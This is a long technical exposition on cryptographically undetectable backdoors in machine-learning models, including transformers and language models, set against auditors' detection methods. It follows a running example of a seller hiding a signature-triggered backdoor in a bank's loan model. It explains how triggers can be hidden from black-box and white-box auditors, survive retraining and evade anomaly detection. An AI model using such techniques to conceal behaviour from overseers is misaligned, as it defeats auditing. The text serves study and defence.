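Without the signing key, no efficient auditor can find a trigger, so a black-box auditor can't tell the altered model from the original. Even seeing a thousand signed applications wouldn't let her sign another, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. The cosine network lacks this property, because one application seen before and after "cleaning" reveals its key. To prove that the signature scheme has it, suppose Snoogle's signed applications did help an outsider find new triggers. She could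 replace the model's verification key with her own, sign as many applications as she liked, and get the same help without seeing Snoogle's.

A white-box auditor who notices the undisguised verification routine should cut it out, because further training will probably leave it intact. The routine outputs "invalid" on every input without a valid signature, and slightly changing one of its weights doesn't alter that, so the gradient for those weights is zero. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect a whole network of threshold units from gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy, so the output never changes and every gradient is zero.

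### From AND gates to threshold gates

How much a model class can hide depends largely on whether it contains pseudorandom functions. If it does, no efficient auditor can relearn every model in the class, even if she chooses the queries. Bogdanov and Rosen explain in *Pseudorandom Functions* that a learner able to predict new values of a pseudorandom function would fail on a truly random one, so its success or failure would tell the two apart. Cryptographers call a pseudorandom function strong if it withstands chosen queries, and weak if it withstands only observers who see its values on random inputs.

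Complexity theorists classify circuits by the kinds of gates they use and by their depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. In all the classes below, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs.

AC0 circuits have constant depth and consist of NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. They can add two numbers, but they can't compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. A low-degree polynomial can approximate any AC0 function, and Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan used this fact to design an algorithm that learns these functions from uniformly random examples. The algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which can be impractical. For example, *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps is about 10^30 when *n* = 1,000.

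Ball, Ducros and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[2] in the Bounded-Query Setting*, point out that two queries are enough to rule out strong pseudorandom functions in AC0. An observer can query a random input, flip one randomly chosen bit, and query again. If the input is long, an AC0 function will nearly always give the same answer twice, while a random function does so half the time.

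*Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) showed that AC0[2] circuits, which add parity gates to AC0, are also learnable in quasi-polynomial time on uniformly random inputs, provided the learner can choose queries. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky had proved in 1987 that every AC0[2] function can be approximated by a polynomial of fairly low degree. This gives a test that separates these functions from random ones, and Carmosino and colleagues turned the test into a learner.

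An auditor limited to polynomial time may still fail to detect behavior hidden in an AC0[2] circuit. Emanuele Viola showed in 2013 how to compute a pseudorandom function in AC0[2] by first compressing the input to a very short string. AC0[2] circuits can handle a computation on so few bits even if it would need stronger gates on longer inputs. The function withstands polynomial-time attackers, and some slower ones, if factoring or a similar problem is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms.

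Ball and colleagues propose a candidate meant to withstand much longer attacks if the attacker can make only a limited number of queries. It mixes the input bits using a secret table of 0s and 1s, adds a secret list of bits, and divides the result into blocks, each made up of small groups of bits. A block counts as a "yes" if at least one of its groups is all 1s, and the output is the parity of the number of "yes" blocks. At a security level of 128, the table would have about 268 million entries, or 34 megabytes, unless the designer used a further assumption to shrink it.

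The evidence for this candidate is that it resists several known kinds of attack, but no proof connects it to an established hard problem. It modifies a 2014 candidate that was only meant to be weak. The 2014 candidate always outputs 0 on the all-zero input, so an attacker can gain an advantage with a single chosen query. Researchers later found a quasi-polynomial-time attack on it that works from random inputs. Two other weak candidates, from 2021, may still resist such attacks.

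TC0 adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1. These gates let a constant-depth circuit multiply a long list of numbers. Naor and Reingold, in *Number Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo Random Functions*, used this to build strong pseudorandom functions in TC0. One construction is secure if factoring is hard, and the other is secure if the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard. In that problem, an attacker who knows *g*, *g*^*a* and *g*^*b* must tell *g*^(*ab*) from a random power of *g*.

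A toy version of the Diffie–Hellman construction assigns the secret numbers 3, 5 and 7 to three input bits. On the input 101, it multiplies the first and third numbers to get 21, then raises 2 to that power and takes the remainder modulo 23, which is 12. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so the circuit can use the exponent 10 instead. It computes 2¹⁰ by multiplying the stored values of 2² and 2⁸, which are 4 and 3. The calculation consists of two products of selected numbers, however many input bits there are.

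A large quantum computer could break both constructions. *Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices* (Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen, 2011) gives lattice-based alternatives that are also shallow enough for TC0 and have no known efficient quantum attack.

NC1 circuits have logarithmic depth and gates with at most two inputs. They can compute everything in TC0, including its pseudorandom functions. If depth is unlimited, any one-way function is enough to build a pseudorandom function. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's 1984 construction builds one from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer random-looking one. But the construction calls the generator once per input bit, in sequence, so the circuit's depth grows with the input length.

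| Class | Gates and depth | Strong pseudorandom functions | Known learners or attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT; constant depth | None | Two chosen queries distinguish; random examples suffice to learn in quasi-polynomial time |
| AC0[2] | Adds parity gates | Secure against polynomial-time attackers if factoring or a similar problem is subexponentially hard | Chosen queries suffice to learn in quasi-polynomial time |
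| TC0 | AC0 plus threshold gates | Yes, if factoring, Diffie–Hellman or lattice problems are hard | Quantum attacks on the first two |
| NC1 | Two-input gates; logarithmic depth | Yes, under the same assumptions | As for TC0 |
| All polynomial-size circuits | Two-input gates; any depth | Yes, if any one-way function exists | No efficient general attack known |

### Hiding one trigger takes less

Restricting models to AC0 rules out strong pseudorandom functions, but a one-way function is enough to conceal a trigger. A pseudorandom function must look random at every input an observer chooses, while a one-way function only has to keep its hidden input from being recovered. Bogdanov and Rosen note that one-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom functions do, but the pseudorandom function may need a much deeper circuit than the one-way function it is built from.

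Benny Applebaum, Yuval Ishai and Eyal Kushilevitz proved in 2004 that one-way functions can be extremely simple. If NC1 contains a one-way function, as the factoring assumption implies, then there is one in which each output bit depends on at most four input bits. They obtain it by adding random bits to the input and splitting each calculation into small pieces. For the parity of four bits, for example, the pieces could be

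x₁ ⊕ r₁, r₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ r₂, r₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ r₃, r₃ ⊕ x₄,

where ⊕ adds two bits and keeps only the parity. Adding all four pieces cancels the random bits *r* and gives the parity of the *x*s. The pieces reveal nothing else about the *x*s, although no piece reads more than three bits. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz do the same for every function in NC1, so anyone who could invert the split version could also invert the original.

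*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a poor backdoor, in which the model checks the least significant digits of the input for a secret password. A white-box auditor can read the password from the code. Snoogle could improve on this by choosing a random password *t* and storing only *f*(*t*), where *f* is one of these simple one-way functions. The model then applies *f* to the least significant digits of the input and compares the result with *f*(*t*). Each bit of the comparison depends on at most four input bits, and a single AND gate combines the results, so the whole check fits into AC0.

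The auditor can see this check, run it on incoming applications, or remove it. But finding a password that passes would require inverting *f*.

The auditor may not even be able to tell whether any password works. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz also obtained pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on at most four input bits. A generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings of its output length. The check has a password if Snoogle stores one of the generator's outputs, but almost certainly has none if he stores a random string. An efficient auditor can't tell which he stored, even if she can read the weights, because that would mean distinguishing the generator's output from a random string.

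The full signature backdoor also fits into AC0. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that Snoogle can attach a record of the verification to each signature, listing the value of every gate in the calculation. The model then only has to confirm that each recorded value follows from the gate's inputs, which takes a small check per gate and one large AND. The sequential work happens before the customer submits the application. The record makes the trigger longer. If verification takes 100,000 gates, the application needs room for about 100,000 extra bits.

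This is consistent with AC0 being learnable. Random examples almost never contain a valid signature, so a model relearned from them will lack the backdoor. If inputs are uniformly random and the auditor has quasi-polynomial time, she can flag a randomly chosen trigger by comparing the relearned model's answer with the suspect model's, but she still can't produce a trigger herself.

### Neural networks and transformers as circuits

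A neural unit that outputs 1 when a weighted sum reaches a cutoff is a weighted threshold gate. It can compute the AND of 1,000 bits by checking whether their sum is at least 1,000. Networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many such units compute exactly the functions in TC0.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how few layers a signature check needs. They use a lattice-based scheme in which a signature is valid if certain sums leave prescribed remainders modulo a number *q*. Each term of a sum is a message bit times a signature bit times a public coefficient. Their four layers work as follows:

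1. Threshold units multiply every message bit by every signature bit.
2. Sine units form the weighted sums, subtract the required remainders, and compute sin(π*z*/*q*) for each result *z*. This is zero exactly when *z* is a multiple of *q*.
3. Threshold units check that each sine is close to zero.
4. A final unit takes the AND of these checks.

With a 256-bit message and a 1,000-bit signature, the verifier's first layer would need 256,000 units. The verifier runs alongside the original network, so it adds no depth if that network already has at least four layers. Goldwasser and colleagues think the verifier would look more like a naturally trained network than an ordinary signature check would, but they couldn't prove that it is undetectable.

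Most of today's language models are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed number of layers and process all its positions in parallel. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC0, provided its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as many complexity theorists believe, no such transformer can evaluate arbitrary Boolean formulas in one pass.

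This limit does little to help an auditor, because TC0 probably contains strong pseudorandom functions and even AC0 can check signatures. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic circuits to build backdoors into transformers, so that even someone with the weights could not feasibly find the trigger.

A transformer can do more if it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, which researchers call chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a polynomial number lets transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With polynomially many steps, a transformer could therefore run any efficient signature check, even one whose operations must be done in sequence. An auditor could see the intermediate results in the transformer's written output but might not recognize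 what they were.

These theorems describe how computing power grows with input length, so they don't determine whether a particular model is large enough to implement a particular signature scheme.

### Whether training would find such a function

A model class can contain a function that ordinary training will never produce. No efficient training method can learn a strong pseudorandom function from its inputs and outputs alone, since success would break the function's security. Consistent with this, poisoned training labels in Kaneko's experiments with language models failed to install a trigger rule that was cryptographically hard to learn. Training is also unlikely to produce a signature check by accident, because the check doesn't improve a model's score when no training example contains a valid signature.

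But training can produce some of the components. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113 used sines and cosines, as the four-layer verifier does to test remainders. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent on a suitably designed network can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. An attacker can also make a hard function easier to teach by providing labels for intermediate steps. A two-input AND gate has only four possible input combinations, so the attacker could train the gates separately and then connect them.

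Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that training would produce a model obfuscated in a looser sense, since people already struggle to reverse-engineer trained networks. Judging the risk by what a model class can compute may therefore greatly overstate it for behavior that nobody planted. It doesn't overstate the risk for a bank that buys its model from Snoogle, because Snoogle can write the cryptographic check directly into the weights and train the rest of the model normally.

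### Hiding the check itself

A white-box auditor can still see Snoogle's signature check. Kalavasis and colleagues hide the check with indistinguishability obfuscation, which the punctured-key attack also uses. They convert a trained network into a Boolean circuit, add the backdoor, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. The conversions round numbers, so the new network only approximately matches the old one.

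The auditor fails because the backdoored network differs from the original by two hidden changes, and telling the networks apart would require detecting one of them. The first change adds a check that compares a generator's output with a stored random string. This check almost certainly never passes, so the circuit still computes the same function, and obfuscation hides the difference. The second change replaces the random string with a real output of the generator, which gives the check a working password. The generator's security hides this change. Kalavasis and colleagues add digital signatures to make the backdoor non-replicable.

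This result covers any training method, whereas the cosine construction covers only one. The result also extends to language models. Snoogle can't hide a signature in the last digits of a number there, so the extension assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. The trigger can then be a particular way of wording a request.

The backdoor is hidden only if the honest model is obfuscated too, and Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest sellers obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets and private training data. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes two obfuscated circuits look alike, but it doesn't make an obfuscated circuit look like an ordinary trained network. This is why Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that obfuscation alone would not make the signature backdoor undetectable to a white-box auditor.

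The bank can therefore avoid this attack by refusing obfuscated models. If it accepts them, it gives up most of the benefit of white-box access, even when every seller is honest. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether anything weaker than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough.

### Circuits of logarithmic depth

Under cryptographic assumptions, the punctured-key attack shows that no efficient auditor can flag triggers in general polynomial-size circuits. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues asked whether logarithmic-depth circuits are efficiently defendable. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas.

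The auditor can't rely on relearning here. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can learn this class if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo the product of two large unknown primes. But this doesn't give the attacker a way to hide his change, since the auditor can flag any exception written openly into the circuit.

The punctured-key attack hides the exception by obfuscating the circuit, and both the original and the altered circuit must belong to the model class after obfuscation. To attack this class, Snoogle would need obfuscated circuits of logarithmic depth. The standard puncturable functions are too deep because they use the 1984 construction, which calls a generator once per input bit. He would have to start from a shallower function, such as a number-theoretic or lattice-based one, and find a way to obfuscate it without adding much depth.

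If the class is defendable, it would be the first natural class known to Christiano and colleagues that allows efficient flagging but not efficient learning. The defense would also cover every subclass, since an attacker with fewer functions to choose from can do no better. That would include the yes-or-no answers of fixed-depth transformers that respond in one pass, because functions in TC0 also have circuits of logarithmic depth. If the class is not defendable, the question would remain open for those transformers, because the attack might need functions they can't compute.

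## Why can shallow trees and low-degree functions not single out rare inputs?

A single AND gate can hide a trigger, because the AND of 100 bits outputs 1 on only one of 2^100 possible inputs. A decision tree that checks at most ten bits of any input cannot single out an input that rare. Because such shallow trees are low-degree polynomials, any two of them either agree on every input or disagree on at least 1/1,024 of all inputs. An auditor who can compare a suspect tree with a trusted one will therefore probably find any difference within a few thousand uniformly random tests.

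### How rarely a polynomial can be nonzero

Any function of *n* bits equals a sum of terms, each a number times a product of some of the bits. No term needs a square or higher power, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis (ECOPRO)* (Filmus, 2025) starts from the theorem that every function has exactly one such polynomial.

The degree of a function is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. The AND of three bits is x₁x₂x₃, which has degree 3. The function that outputs 1 when three bits are all equal has degree only 2, because it equals

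1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

A polynomial of degree *d* is either zero on every input or nonzero on at least a fraction 2^(−*d*) of inputs. Rajagopalan and Saurabh (2026) call this result the Ore–Schwartz–Zippel–DeMillo–Lipton lemma in *On Non-Deterministic Representation of Boolean Functions*.

The proof is by induction on the number of bits. A nonzero polynomial in no bits is a nonzero constant, so it is nonzero everywhere. Suppose the claim holds for polynomials in *n* − 1 bits, and take a nonzero polynomial *p* of degree *d* in *n* bits. Setting the last bit to 0 gives a polynomial *p*₀ in the other bits, and setting it to 1 gives *p*₁.

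- If neither *p*₀ nor *p*₁ is zero everywhere, each has degree at most *d* and is nonzero on at least 2^(−*d*) of its half of the inputs. So *p* is nonzero on at least 2^(−*d*) of all inputs.
- If *p*₀ is zero everywhere, every term of *p* contains the last bit. Then *p* = *x*ₙ*p*₁, and *p*₁ has degree at most *d* − 1. It is nonzero on at least 2^(−(*d*−1)) of its half, which is 2^(−*d*) of all inputs. If *p*₁ is zero everywhere instead, *p* = (1 − *x*ₙ)*p*₀ and the same argument works.

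The product of *d* bits meets the bound exactly, since it is nonzero only when all *d* bits are 1. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of bits, so it is the same for a form with 50 features as for one with a million.

If two functions have degree at most *d*, so does their difference. The functions therefore either agree everywhere or differ on at least a fraction 2^(−*d*) of inputs. For *d* = 10, about 4,700 uniformly random tests expose a difference with 99 percent probability, and any input that exposes one is a trigger. Each additional degree doubles the number of tests needed. Degree 5 takes about 145, degree 20 about 4.8 million, and degree 30 about 4.9 billion.

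### Shallow trees have low degree

To turn a tree into a polynomial, we can write one product for each leaf. Suppose a tree first asks whether an applicant has a job (x₁). If so, it approves unless the applicant has defaulted before (x₂). If not, it approves only if the applicant owns a home (x₃). Two of the leaves approve, and the tree equals

x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₃,

which has degree 2. As Bun explains in *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (2022), whether an input reaches a given leaf of a depth-*d* tree depends on at most *d* bits. The whole tree is a sum of such conditions, so its degree is at most *d*.

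If two depth-10 trees disagree on an input, the lemma guarantees that they disagree on at least 1 in 1,024 inputs. Following the paths alone would give a weaker guarantee. The trees also disagree on every input that takes the same path through each tree. Because the two paths together fix at most 20 bits, this guarantees disagreement on only about one input in a million.

The degree can also be much lower than the depth. A tree must read all three bits to confirm that they are equal, but the function has degree 2. In the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2021) applies this test to three groups of three bits, then to the three results. The combined function needs a tree of depth 9 but has degree 4. Any two different functions of degree 4 differ on at least 1/16 of all inputs.

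O'Donnell also uses the lemma to show that a yes-or-no decision of degree *k* depends on at most *k*2^(*k*−1) features. The change in the decision when one feature goes from 0 to 1 is a polynomial in the other features with degree at most *k* − 1, so it is zero everywhere or nonzero on at least a 2^(−(*k*−1)) fraction of inputs. If *k* = 5, flipping any feature that matters changes the decision on at least one application in 16. Averaged over all inputs, at most *k* features would change the decision if flipped, so at most 5 × 16 = 80 features matter.

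The bank could use this to detect Snoogle's trick with the last digits of the loan amount, if the form stores the amount in binary. If the decision has degree 5 and depends on a low-order digit, flipping that digit changes the decision on at least 1 in 16 random applications. Evaluating about 70 random applications, each with the digit set to 0 and to 1, would reveal the dependence with 99 percent probability. The auditor can do this without knowing the correct decision on any application, as long as she knows that a difference of a few cents shouldn't matter.

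These limits apply to the decision, which can have a much higher degree than the score behind it. For example, the sum of 100 bits has degree 1, but a model that approves whenever the sum is at least 100 computes the AND of all 100 bits, which has degree 100 and approves only one input. For linear scores with a cutoff, the lemma implies only that two distinct scores differ on at least half of all inputs. Those differences may be so small that the decisions differ on only one input.

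### A reference and the right inputs

The 2^(−*d*) bound holds only if the reference that the auditor compares the model with also has low degree. Suppose the bank must refuse one person who is on a sanctions list. A shallow tree can't make an exception for one name among millions, so it may approve that person. The model would then be wrong on a very rare input even though it has low degree. The restriction therefore rules out legitimate rare exceptions along with any that the seller might want to hide.

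Noisy labels also make the change harder to detect. Suppose the auditor can only check the model against the bank's past cases, and 5 percent of their labels are wrong. Changing the model on one input in 1,024 then raises its measured error rate from 5 to about 5.09 percent. She would need roughly 250,000 cases for that increase to reach two standard errors, and she would also have to know what error rate to expect from the unaltered model.

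Even without a reference, an auditor can find out exactly what the model does. O'Donnell shows that a learner can recover every function of degree *k* exactly from uniformly random examples, in time *n*^*k* times a factor polynomial in *n* and 2^*k*. In a depth-*k* tree with whole-number outputs, the weight of each parity (a product of features written as +1 or −1) is a multiple of 2^(−*k*), so the learner can estimate the weight from examples and round to the exact value. With 100 features and *k* = 5, the learner must estimate about 79 million weights. A learner who chooses the queries can recover a depth-*k* tree in time polynomial in *n* and 2^*k*, which is much faster when there are many features. A black-box auditor can therefore get a complete description of the tree, including its behavior on rare inputs, but she must still decide which of its answers are wrong.

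The bound also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose each bit is independent but equals 1 with probability only 0.01. The same induction works if we weight the two halves by 0.99 and 0.01, and the guaranteed fraction falls from 2^(−*d*) to 0.01^*d*. Two depth-5 trees might then differ on one input in ten billion, if they differ only when five particular bits all equal 1.

If the bits are correlated, there may be no lower limit on how often a nonzero low-degree polynomial takes a nonzero value. For example, suppose a form asks for the same fact twice, and honest applicants always answer consistently. If x₁ and x₂ are the two answers, the polynomial x₁(1 − x₂) is zero on every honest application, although it would be nonzero a quarter of the time on uniformly random bits.

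Numerical features cause the same problem. A tree can single out the exact amount $10,000.00 with two tests, whether the amount is at least $10,000.00 and whether it is at least $10,000.01. If amounts are spread evenly up to $50,000, about one application in five million has that amount. The two tests almost always give the same result, so their results are far from independent random bits. A tree that could test only the binary digits of the amount in cents would need about 23 tests.

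An auditor whose reference is a program can avoid these problems by testing both the model and the reference on uniformly random bits. If both have low degree in those bits and agree on enough tests, they very probably agree on every input, so the distribution of real applications no longer matters. This doesn't work when the reference is human judgment, because loan officers can't label nonsensical applications. Also, a difference the auditor finds may be on an application that no one could submit.

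### Flagging inputs that reach deep leaves

The bound gives little protection if a tree has some very long branches. Two trees of depth 40 can differ on only one input in a trillion, which random testing is very unlikely to find. Christiano and colleagues describe a run-time defense for this case, which flags any input that takes unusually many questions to classify. The defense works in their game when the trigger is chosen at random and the inputs are uniformly random bits.

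Suppose the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 leaves and disagree on at most a 2^(−40) fraction of inputs. The auditor flags every input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

She rarely flags an ordinary input. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 with probability 2^(−20), and any deeper leaf with lower probability. There are at most 1,000 leaves at depth 20 or more, so a random input reaches one of them with probability at most 1,000 × 2^(−20), or about 0.00095.

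To see why the auditor flags the trigger, suppose the original tree needs *a* questions to classify it and the altered tree needs *b*. Any input that gives the same answers reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. The questions involve at most *a* + *b* different bits, so the trees disagree on at least 2^(−(*a*+*b*)) of all inputs. Since they disagree on at most 2^(−40), *a* + *b* must be at least 40, and at least one of the two leaves has depth 20 or more. The attacker chose the original tree before seeing the trigger, so the trigger reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability below 0.001. Otherwise the deep leaf is in the altered tree, where she sees it.

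She needs no random examples and does not have to relearn anything, but the cutoff depends on how rare the hidden behavior is. If the trees may disagree on one input in a billion (about 2^(−30)), she can only be sure that the two depths add up to 30. A cutoff of 15 would catch the trigger about 97 percent of the time, but she might flag up to 3 percent of ordinary applications.

The trigger has to be random only because the original tree may have deep leaves. In the example with a cutoff of 20, she will catch any trigger that the original tree classifies within 20 questions, even if a customer chose it. An attacker who could pick the trigger would look for an input that reaches a deep leaf in the original tree, then alter the tree so that the same input reaches a shallow one.

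Christiano and colleagues' proof requires the bits to be independent. If a form instead records an applicant's postcode with 10,000 boxes, exactly one of which is ticked, a depth-1 tree that checks a single box can single out one applicant in 10,000. The auditor could catch this by measuring how often real applications reach each leaf, rather than the tree's depth. But this check also fails if the form contains thousands of near-copies of the same feature, each wrong for a different small group of people. An attacker who knows which applicant is the trigger could replace the feature the tree uses with a copy that is wrong for that applicant. The altered tree would still have depth 1, and about as many applications as before would reach each leaf.

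When the bits are independent and uniform, the bank can also apply the depth rule in advance. It can cut off every branch at depth 20 and send the applications that reach that depth to a loan officer, who would see fewer than one in a thousand random applications. This removes whatever the deeper branches contained without anyone needing to decide whether it was malicious.

### Functions that are only nearly low-degree

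O'Donnell uses a similar cut to show that every small tree is close to a shallow one. Cutting a tree with *s* leaves at depth log₂(*s*/ε) changes its answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs. With 1,000 leaves and ε = 0.01, a depth of 17 is enough. But the rare exceptions may all be below the cut, so a tree can be close to a low-degree function and still contain them.

Fourier weight measures how close a function is to having low degree. If the output is also written as +1 or −1, the squares of a function's parity weights add up to 1. The Fourier weight above degree *d* is the sum of the squared weights of all parities that involve more than *d* features. Bun shows that this sum is the smallest mean squared error that any polynomial of degree *d* can achieve, and that the best polynomial achieves it by leaving out the larger parities.

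Linial, Mansour and Nisan's low-degree approximation of AC0 functions is accurate in this sense because almost all of the functions' Fourier weight is at low degree. For a circuit with *s* gates and depth *k*, Avishay Tal later lowered the degree needed for an error of ε to about log^(*k*−1)(*s*) · log(1/ε), ignoring constants. With a million gates, depth 2 and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 130, even if the circuit has many thousands of inputs.

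The proof uses Johan Håstad's switching lemma, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) notes. When most of the input bits are fixed at random, an AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0 and becomes constant, and an OR gate almost certainly receives a 1. Layer by layer, the circuit usually shrinks to a shallow decision tree, which has low degree. But a large parity is still a parity of all its bits that remain free. The original function therefore cannot have much weight on large parities, because the shrunken function would then usually have high degree.

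The argument concerns what usually happens, so it can miss rare exceptions, as an AND of 100 bits shows. The AND has exact degree 100, but the constant answer "no" is correct on all but one of its 2^100 inputs. The AND's total Fourier weight above degree 0 is only about 4 × 2^(−100), or 3 × 10^(−30), spread evenly over about 10^30 parities. Fourier weight therefore barely distinguishes the AND from a function that never approves anyone.

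The same is true of any rare exception. If two ±1 functions differ on a fraction *p* of inputs, the squared differences between their parity weights add up to 4*p*. For an exception on one input in a billion, the total is four billionths. An auditor who estimates the weights from random examples therefore can't detect the exception any better than ordinary testing. Linial, Mansour and Nisan's learning algorithm estimates the weights of all parities up to some degree and outputs the sign of the resulting polynomial. Given examples of the 100-bit AND, it would almost certainly produce a model that always answers "no".

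A seller could therefore plant a trigger in a model and still satisfy a contract that requires 99.9 percent of the model's Fourier weight to be at degree 10 or below. If the contract requires all of the weight to be at degree 10 or below, any two models that satisfy it either agree on every input or differ on at least one input in 1,024.

### A trigger that looks ordinary at every gate

The depth rule for trees is a mechanistic defense. Mark Xu, one of Christiano's coauthors, discussed this general approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, on the podcast AXRP (2023). For a Boolean formula, an auditor might record which combinations of 0s and 1s each gate receives on random inputs, then flag any input that gives a gate a rare combination.

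Thomas Read's formula defeats this method. It approves inputs that end in two 1s, plus the trigger, whose bits are all 1 except the last. It keeps one running bit *r*, which starts as *x*₁. For each *i* from 2 to *n* − 1, it replaces *r* with

(r OR (xₙ AND xᵢ)) AND xᵢ,

and the final value of *r* is the answer.

If *x*ₙ is 1, each step copies *x*ᵢ into *r*, so the answer is *x*ₙ₋₁. If *x*ₙ is 0, *r* stays 1 only while every bit so far has been 1. The same gates copy one bit at a time on half of all inputs and check for the trigger on the other half.

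On the trigger, each OR gate receives a 1 from *r* and a 0 from (*x*ₙ AND *x*ᵢ). This combination also occurs whenever *x*ₙ and the previous bit are both 1 and the current bit is 0, which is true of one random input in eight. Each combination that an AND gate receives on the trigger occurs on at least a quarter of random inputs. An auditor who looks at one gate at a time will therefore see nothing unusual.

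She would see the problem if she looked at three signals together. On the trigger, *r* is 1, (*x*ₙ AND *x*ᵢ) is 0 and *x*ᵢ is 1. This can happen only if *x*ₙ is 0 and the first *i* bits are all 1, so by step 20 it happens on about one random input in two million. But she would have to know which signals to combine. A circuit with 1,000 signals has about 166 million groups of three, and another formula might require her to check larger groups. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms, because an ordinary input will give some groups a rare combination by chance. If she looked at all the input bits together, nearly every application would be new to her.

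Rewriting the formula as a decision tree makes the rare condition visible. The tree needs only *n* + 2 leaves and tests *x*ₙ first. If *x*ₙ is 1, the tree tests *x*ₙ₋₁ and stops. If *x*ₙ is 0, it tests the other bits one by one and stops at the first 0. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth *n*, so for *n* = 100 the depth rule would flag it. The tree exposes the trigger because each path records every condition the input has met, which Read's formula compresses into a single bit.

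This function is easy to rewrite because it is simple. Multiplying out the brackets in other formulas can produce a huge number of terms. For example, an AND of 30 brackets, each an OR of two different variables, expands into about a billion terms.

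## Which model classes can be checked over every input?

An auditor who has a model's full description can sometimes avoid both random testing and rewriting the model. For some model classes, an algorithm can go through the description and answer a question about every possible input at once. Four of these questions matter to the bank:

- Does any application receive a particular output?
- Do two models agree on every application?
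- How many of the possible applications receive a particular output?
- Can a customer reverse the decision on a given application by changing at most *k* features?

If the bank trusts one of two models, it can solve trigger finding with an algorithm that returns an input on which the two give different outputs. The answer to the question about *k* changes determines whether Snoogle could help a particular customer.

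### Trees and decision diagrams

In a decision tree with yes-or-no features, the auditor can answer all four questions from the leaves. A leaf whose path tests *d* different features receives a fraction 2^(−*d*) of all inputs, so she can count the approved inputs by adding the fractions for the approving leaves. To find the smallest change that reverses a rejection, she counts the features on each approving leaf's path whose required values differ from those in the application. The lowest count is the number of features the customer has to change.

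An auditor can compare two decision trees by taking one leaf from each and checking whether the two paths contradict each other. If they don't, and the leaves give different outputs, the trees disagree on every input that follows both paths. Checking every pair of leaves finds any difference between the trees, however rare. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each require a million comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds.

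A decision tree needs 2^100 leaves to compute the parity of 100 bits, because it has to read every bit on every path. A decision diagram, which is like a tree whose branches can merge again, needs only 199 questions, because after each bit it only has to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, showed that counting the approved inputs and finding the smallest change that flips a decision take polynomial time for every free decision diagram, one in which no path asks about the same feature twice. To count, the auditor works upward from the leaves, calculating the fraction of inputs approved from each question onward as the average of the fractions for its two branches.

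*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen ways of representing Boolean functions by their size and by which questions about them can be answered quickly. If two decision diagrams test their variables in the same order on every path, a fast algorithm can decide whether they agree on every input. Nobody knows a fast deterministic algorithm for free diagrams in general, which test each variable at most once per path but can use different orders on different paths. However, Manuel Blum, Ashok Chandra and Mark Wegman published a fast randomized test in 1980 that is almost always right.

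Their test compares the two functions' polynomials. The auditor picks a large prime *p* and assigns each feature a random number *r* between 0 and *p* − 1. She then works up each diagram from the leaves, and at each question she computes

(1 − r) × (value of the "no" branch) + r × (value of the "yes" branch),

keeping only the remainder modulo *p*. The number at the top is the value of the diagram's polynomial. Two diagrams for the same function always give the same number. If the functions differ, even on a single input, their polynomials differ too, and with 100 features they give the same number with probability at most 100/*p*. For a prime near one billion, that is one in ten million. A black-box auditor can't use this test, because the model only accepts 0s and 1s.

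If the numbers differ, the auditor can find a trigger. She sets the first feature to 0 in both diagrams and repeats the test. If the diagrams still differ, she keeps the 0, and otherwise she changes it to 1. After doing this for all 100 features, she has an input on which the diagrams disagree.

Counting and the randomized test also work for d-DNNF, a more compact format. A d-DNNF is a circuit of AND and OR gates in which the inputs to an AND gate never share a feature and at most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time. To count, the auditor multiplies the fractions at each AND gate and adds them at each OR gate.

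These formats are too weak to hide a signature check. If a free diagram of manageable size could verify signatures, anyone could forge a signature by fixing the message and following a path to an accepting leaf. A diagram for a secure signature scheme must therefore be too large to write down. The same weakness rules out some harmless models. Darwiche and Marquis report that some short formulas have no free diagram of polynomial size.

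### Why a sum of trees is hard to check

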